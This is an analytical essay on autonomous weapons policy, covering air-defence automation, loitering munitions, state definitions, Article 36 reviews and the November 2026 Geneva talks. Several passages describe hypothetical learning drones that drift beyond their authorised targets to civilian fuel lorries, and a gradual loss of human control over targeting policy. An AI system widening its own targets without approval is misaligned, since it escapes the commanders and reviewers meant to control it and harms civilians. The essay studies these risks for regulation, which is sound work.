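During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The official British inquiry, which Huelss quotes, found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide. The authorities cleared the crew of wrongdoing because it had followed procedure, and the Patriot stayed in service. Huelss concludes that a procedural norm had emerged for what counts as acceptable human control.

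The case does show people using a procedure to judge conduct. But it would be unfair to punish soldiers for doing what the army had taught them, even if the training was bad. The inquiry also noted that the training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. So the investigators still had a standard that the routine failed to meet.

Bode and Watts similarly found that experts recognised the operators' role as a serious problem and that armies made some tactical changes, but this did not lead to a fundamental rethink of whether to keep adding automation.

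### Drones and decision-support software

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) extends the argument to loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, and to software that helps officers choose targets. The anti-personnel loitering munitions in her sample can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The person who launches one may not know where it will strike or who will be there. She concludes that decades of practice have led states to accept reduced human control as appropriate, without anyone intending this.

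A dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, complicates this conclusion. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator carried out its missions in full, but it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Bode uses the case to show how uncertain outsiders are about what such drones can do. STM's denial also suggests that the public norm of human control still had some influence, since the company would have had less reason to deny autonomous attacks on people if it had thought they were respectable.

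Practice may have changed since then. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of an attack.

### Does practice cause the change?

Human control has shrunk in air defence, and states have tolerated this, but one need not have caused the other. Faster missiles could explain both. A navy whose ships have ten seconds to respond will automate its guns and accept that the operators can do little. It may always have believed that operators should have as much control as time allows, in which case automating the guns did not change its standard.

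Attacks that armies plan hours in advance would better test whether a standard has spread from settings where speed is necessary to ones where it is not. It would have spread if officers defended a ten-second check of such a target by pointing out that air defence crews get no longer. Decision-support software is a natural place to look for this, but most public reporting covers only three cases: the American Project Maven and the systems used in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Hamas wars. Bode considers these cases representative, but she infers the norm largely from how states use the systems. Showing that this use also produced the norm would require separate evidence of what people think is acceptable.

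The air defence evidence also comes disproportionately from major failures. Bode said in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that such failures often made people more willing to talk and led to more reports. They are therefore a sensible place to start, but an operator who correctly overruled a machine on an ordinary day probably left fewer records. Her team cannot observe exercises in Russia or China, so it compares informal conversations with public documents.

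Bode and Huelss offer American drone strikes as a precedent. They argue that the strikes set new standards for killing suspected terrorists abroad because the strikes suited the military and protected its troops, and the public partly accepted them. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". But a single poll cannot show that drones changed anyone's opinion, since the same voters might have approved of strikes by piloted aircraft.

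Using a weapon does not always make it acceptable. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss note that comprehensive regulation and stigmatisation of chemical and nuclear weapons came only after states had used them in the world wars. States banned blinding lasers, however, before these were fully operational. After soldiers used poison gas throughout much of the First World War, many people concluded that nobody should use it again. A shorter check at an operator's console may be less likely to cause such a reaction because the public never sees it, but this is a guess about why some practices become norms and others taboos.

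The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation reduced human control without much public debate. It is plausible that the practice also changed people's standards, but nobody has ruled out the other explanations. Bode and Huelss presented their 2018 article as the outline of a research programme, and the causal claim was still at that stage.

### Is Skynet a distraction?

Bode and Huelss worry that science fiction makes autonomous weapons look like a problem that may never arrive, and so hides the effects of the weapons that armies already have. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, similarly criticizes the wider debate for treating autonomous weapons as a future problem when existing ones have already influenced how states think about human control.

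In 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few people would say that a Phalanx gun understands intent, so it would not count as autonomous, however little its operators did. Bode and Huelss argue that Britain had in effect defined away the problems of near-term weapons. A government that uses such a definition can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it already has.

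People can attend to distant and present risks at the same time, and the same work may help with both. For example, an army that recorded every change to its targeting rules would find it easier to notice both a weapon that had drifted from its orders and officers who had gradually lowered their standards.

Frightening images may also draw attention to less dramatic problems. Bode and Huelss themselves credit campaigners, chiefly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with a vital role in putting autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. A campaign about how long a Patriot operator has to think would probably not have done as well.

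Diplomats' time is limited, however, and a treaty must define the weapons it covers. If negotiators set the threshold at a machine like Skynet, the treaty would exclude current weapons, whereas the usual definition covers both. The distraction argument is therefore a convincing warning against defining the problem by Skynet, but it gives little reason to stop discussing Skynet.

### Films and opinions about regulation

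In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis, Bode and Mohan investigated whether films influence opinion about autonomous weapons. The polling company YouGov surveyed 510 adults in India for them in January 2023, online and in English.

The survey described four kinds of story about weaponised AI and asked which had most influenced respondents' thinking.

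| Story | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Dominance: AI produces more capable weapons, which can attack or protect the people who made them | 35% |
| Uprising: a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators | 25% |
| Alienation: AI raises questions about what it means to be human | 19% |
| Gratification: AI provides friendship, service or protection | 16% |
| None of these | 5% |

The Skynet story of a machine uprising thus came second to one about powerful weapons that serve humans. Respondents also mentioned Indian films such as *Robot* (2010), in which a scientist builds an android for the army. Unlike Skynet, the android turns murderous because a rival installs a chip in it, and after its maker removes the chip, it obeys an instruction to deactivate itself.

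Of the respondents, 57 per cent said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons, 23 per cent said it had not and 20 per cent were unsure. But when asked to explain how, half answered "I don't know". Another 15 per cent gave invalid answers, including pasted text and some that seemed to be AI-generated. Bode and Mohan therefore treat the finding about regulation as inconclusive.

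The survey may also have prompted some of the answers. Earlier questions showed respondents pictures that included a humanoid killer robot, and asked which films they had seen from a list that included *The Terminator*. An online survey in English also misses most Indians. India is unusual too, as the only country where a majority supported autonomous weapons in a separate 2020 survey by the polling company Ipsos.

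The survey does not test whether Skynet distracts people from existing weapons, because it had no question about how much they worried about those weapons. Researchers could test this by showing a clip from *The Terminator* to a random half of the participants and then asking everyone about air defence guns. If anything, the written answers slightly support the reply to the distraction argument, since some respondents cited films as a reason for caution and only one specifically opposed regulation.

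### Losing control of policy by degrees

According to Huelss, the US surveillance programme SKYNET used machine learning to search the records of 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for unusual patterns of behaviour, in order to inform targeted killing. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of journeys and phone calls he had made for his reporting.

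Huelss takes this to mean that an algorithm was deciding what counts as a legitimate target. This claim goes further than the public evidence, since American officials had already decided to target al-Qaeda, and identifying a suspect is not the same as ordering an attack. Officials want to know who belongs to al-Qaeda, but the program flags people who move around unusually. The danger is that officials will come to treat unusual movement as sufficient grounds for an attack, making the program's measure their policy. The United States has also carried out "signature strikes", which target people for suspicious patterns of behaviour without identifying them as individuals.

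In the rocket launcher example, a person set the policy by choosing the 50-metre radius, although that person was an engineer with no authority over rules of engagement. Suppose instead that a program updates the radius based on where the army has killed fighters near launchers. The army records everyone it kills inside the radius as a fighter, so each increase produces new records that seem to justify another. If every update adds 10 per cent, the radius reaches 97 metres after seven updates, and the circle covers almost four times its original area.

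An officer reads each proposal carefully, sees that it differs only slightly from the current rule, and approves it. But earlier proposals have already shifted that rule. It would help to compare the new radius with the original 50 metres, or to test it on cases that military lawyers had decided independently of the program. More time would not help, because the officer already has enough to review each proposal properly, unlike a commander who gives nominal approval by signing rules without reading them.

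Gradual acceptance of this kind could take people out of the policy loop in practice, even if the machine had no moral agency. On the functional reading, the weapon would still not have norms of its own, because a human approved every change. The officers could also restore the old radius whenever they liked.

Huelss warns that norms governing force may be "increasingly created by machines". The launcher example shows how that could happen. The air defence evidence, however, concerns how closely people supervise attacks, and does not show that they have let a machine change their views about whom they may kill.

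## How states and proposed laws treat weapons that change their own rules

An officer who approves a slowly growing attack radius breaks a rule only if a law or policy requires armies to keep track of what their weapons may attack. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. Their official definitions of these weapons range from one that includes ship-defence guns to one that no existing weapon seems to meet.

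### Three official tests

The United States uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends only on whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The Department of Defense adopted this definition in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and kept its substance when it reissued its policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The definition covers a Phalanx gun in automatic mode and would also cover the fictional Skynet.

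American diplomats have been less keen to negotiate a definition for international law. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the UN talks, recommended identifying what such weapons have in common instead.

Britain's 2017 test was much more demanding, since a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". That test has become hard to apply, because a language model can now turn an order such as "keep the bridge open until dusk" into a list of tasks, and people could disagree about whether it understood the order. Even if a simple drone's targets drifted and it killed many people, the test would not count it as autonomous.

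China's test is the narrowest. In 2018, China proposed five essential features of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a post on an internet forum. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses almost the same five to mark out a class of "unacceptable" weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
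- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities further than people expected.

China suggests banning weapons that have all five features. It describes acceptable weapons as ones that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

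Many weapons fit neither description. An ordinary mine kills without anyone's control, nobody can call it off, and it explodes under soldiers and children alike. But it does not learn, so it has only four of the five features that would make it "unacceptable". It is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it.

"Evolution" also differs from a change in a weapon's rules. A flight agent that dodges a missile with a turn no pilot has tried may exceed expectations without changing whom it attacks. A drone that starts attacking ambulances has changed its targets but may have gained no capability. A weapon with its own norms might also be quite selective about whom it killed, and China's ban would then not apply to it, because the ban covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately.

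The table compares the three tests. The drone in the third column can change its own list of targets, but its operators can still switch it off.

| Test | Phalanx in automatic mode | Drone that changes its own targets | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Not covered | Covered only if it understands intent | Probably covered |
| China's "unacceptable" class, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

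### A ban on weapons that nobody has

China's proposed ban probably wouldn't prohibit any weapon that an army now owns. It would add little even for future weapons, because the duty of distinction already makes it unlawful to attack people without distinguishing combatants from civilians.

This has made some observers suspicious. Lawfare, a website about national security law, finds "strategic ambiguity" in China's diplomacy. China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2016. In its April 2018 position paper, it dropped that support and defined the weapons very narrowly, but a few days later its delegation called for a ban. A government can win goodwill by opposing autonomous weapons under a definition that exempts its own programmes. China also argued in 2022 that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. But the narrow definition does not prove bad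 faith, because a government that sincerely feared runaway machines and wanted to keep its air defences might have defined the weapons in much the same way.

There is a good case for such a ban even if it prohibits nothing today. States give up a weapon most easily before they own it, when no general has planned around it and no factory depends on orders for it. China's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies had such lasers fully in service. Commanders don't much want weapons that rewrite their orders, so few would object to a ban now. They might object later if they believed a rival's drones had gained an advantage by choosing their own targets. Manufacturers already promise defence systems that will keep improving after armies buy them, so a ban may become harder to agree on.

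The comparison with lasers is limited because states would have great difficulty checking whether others were keeping an agreement on weapons that change their own rules. An inspector can examine a laser and work out whether its makers built it to blind people. But a drone that can change its own targets may look exactly like one that cannot, and its owner could turn one into the other with a software update.

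A ban on deliberately building such weapons would also do little about accidental changes, which are more likely. It would still be worth including as one article of a treaty, because states would give up almost nothing and military lawyers would have a clear rule to apply. It would be harmful if governments treated it as the whole treaty and stopped discussing the weapons they use.

### Welsh's line and the Red Cross's line

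Welsh would require humans to stay in the policy loop, where they decide what a weapon may attack. In his 2019 paper, he drafted two versions of a possible treaty protocol. The first requires a human decision between selecting a target and engaging it, roughly what campaigners wanted. The second requires only that humans stay in the wider loop, which includes defining the classes of target. He wrote the second so that it would not ban any existing weapon, hoping states would accept it more readily.

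The second version is still much stricter than China's proposal. It would ban any weapon that defined its own targets, even one that had an off switch and killed selectively. But it would not stop people from choosing terrible targets, such as every man of a certain age in a city, so other laws would have to forbid that.

After the 2026 conference in Geneva, the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, Anews reported. Its working paper from earlier that year applies the first prohibition to weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second would affect weapons that armies already have, such as a sentry gun that fires at people in its automatic mode.

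The two proposals give different results for a weapon that learns in use. In one hypothetical case, an army sends drones to destroy armoured vehicles on a supply road. After each attack, the drones adjust their recognition model according to whether the target exploded a second time, which often means that it was carrying ammunition. Fuel lorries also explode a second time. Two weeks later, the drones are attacking civilian fuel lorries without approval from headquarters.

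Under Welsh's rule, the army's lawyers could argue that a human defined the target class as armoured vehicles, that this definition still stands, and that the drones are making mistakes. A critic would reply that drones which attack fuel lorries day after day have acquired a new class of target, and the record of attacks would fit either account.

A treaty could ban any weapon that can, without a person's approval, change which objects it treats as targets. The drones would then be illegal at launch, before they hit any lorries. But the ban would also cover a drone that learned only to recognise tanks through smoke, because that too changes which objects it treats as targets.

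Applying the ICRC's rule does not require settling whether the drones have a new rule or are making mistakes. Engineers can test the model that the drones carry on the first morning, but not the one they will carry two weeks later, because that depends on what the drones attack and what explodes. If the commander cannot say what the drones will treat as a target by then, he or she cannot limit their effects, and the ICRC's rule prohibits the army from using them.

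Predictability is a matter of degree, however. Suppose engineers expect a frozen model to attack a civilian vehicle by mistake in 1 attack out of 200, and a learning model, after two weeks, to do so somewhere between 1 time in 500 and 1 time in 20. The learning model may be safer, but it may also make up to ten times as many of these mistakes as the frozen one. Under the ICRC's approach, that uncertainty would count against the learning model. A government that wanted the drones would point to the 1-in-500 estimate. If the drones learned for only an hour before going back to the tested model, the range might be narrow enough for a cautious lawyer to accept.

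The ICRC's rule on predictability would also fail to cover a case that Welsh's rule covers. If the drones learned only at night and ran thorough tests each morning, a commander who received the results could predict the day's attacks quite well, including those on lorries. Other law would still forbid attacks on civilian lorries. But if the new class of targets were lawful, such as enemy radio masts, and nobody had to approve it, only Welsh's rule would prevent the attacks. His rule is therefore more useful for weapons that learn between missions, and the ICRC's for weapons that learn during them.

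### When a changed weapon needs a fresh review

States can already review a weapon of this kind under existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined it to determine whether any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results.

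A reviewer checks whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The answers for a rifle depend on its design and stay valid until the design changes. But the answers for the drones on the supply road depend largely on the recognition model, and the drones start to alter the approved model after their first attack.

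Article 36 does not specify when a weapon already in service counts as new again, since adoption is the last stage it mentions. One sensible reading is that a weapon is new if it has changed in a way that could change the result of its legal review. A better ability to recognise tanks through smoke would not normally call for a fresh review, but an added class of target or a higher limit on acceptable civilian harm would.

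American practice is close to this. The US Army requires a new legal review after substantial changes, and the Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions or target sets differ substantially from those they approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a system must also be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning.

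These rules can work when engineers install an update, because someone knows the weapon has changed and can keep it on the ground. A drone that learns in use might cross the threshold mid-flight. If every change required a review, the army would have to recall the drone after its first attack. A rule that covered only substantial changes would require a way to measure them while the drone was flying.

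The drone could do some of this itself. Before using an altered model, it could run the model on stored photographs and return to the reviewed version if the model marked any ambulance as a target. Much would depend on the number of photographs. If the altered model mistakes 1 ambulance in 100 for a target, the chance that a test with 50 photographs of ambulances misses the fault is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

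With 300 photographs, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. This assumes the photographs are a fair sample of the ambulances the drone will meet. They will not be if the enemy paints its ambulances differently or the engineers took all the photographs in summer.

Lawyers could instead review the learning process and set limits on what it may change. They might let the drone improve its recognition of tanks but forbid it to add other vehicles to its targets. This is more practical than reviewing each version, but someone has to enforce the limits. Simple code can keep a drone inside an area on a map by checking its coordinates, but it cannot enforce a ban on attacking fuel lorries in the same way, because the drone relies on the learned model to recognise them. A second, frozen model could check the first, though it would have faults of its own.

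Lundgren and Wood argue that a system able to alter its own program in real time could almost never pass the necessary tests. If they are right, an honest review under Article 36 would already rule out weapons that learn without limits, though a government that badly wanted such a weapon might still approve it in a secret review.

Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to shorten the approval process for counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". Ten days may be enough for a device that jams a drone's radio. But if a weapon's software keeps changing, an official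 who suspects a material change has to show that it creates a new risk in order to repeat a safety review, and the policy requires a signed explanation for every rejected request.

### The rewriting of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon may soon revise its rule about approving changed weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

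CSIS, a think tank in Washington, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This would help the definition cover weapons that change their own rules, because the change may happen in a planning system at headquarters. If that system added a class of target and sent the update to a drone, the drone would only be following instructions, and a reviewer who examined only the drone would find nothing different.

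A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them and intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use these records to find out when the drones on the supply road began to attack fuel lorries and what caused the change.

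The bill's future is uncertain, and Liang reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A rule that requires new approval after a substantial change can do little if nobody monitors the weapon, and monitoring is already uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon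 guidelines encourage this. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

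Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

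The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others want. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, blames years of stalemate largely on states that exploited this rule. Consensus also favours narrow bans, because every government can accept a ban on weapons that none of them has. A ban on self-evolving weapons might therefore survive the next two years of talks more easily than the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

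The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. Public accounts describe a plan to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but don't make clear whether the text addresses weapons that modify themselves. The experts could cover such weapons without defining "evolution" by requiring a person to approve any new class of target before a weapon attacks it. They could put that requirement in a protocol or a political declaration, but only a protocol would legally bind the states that joined it.
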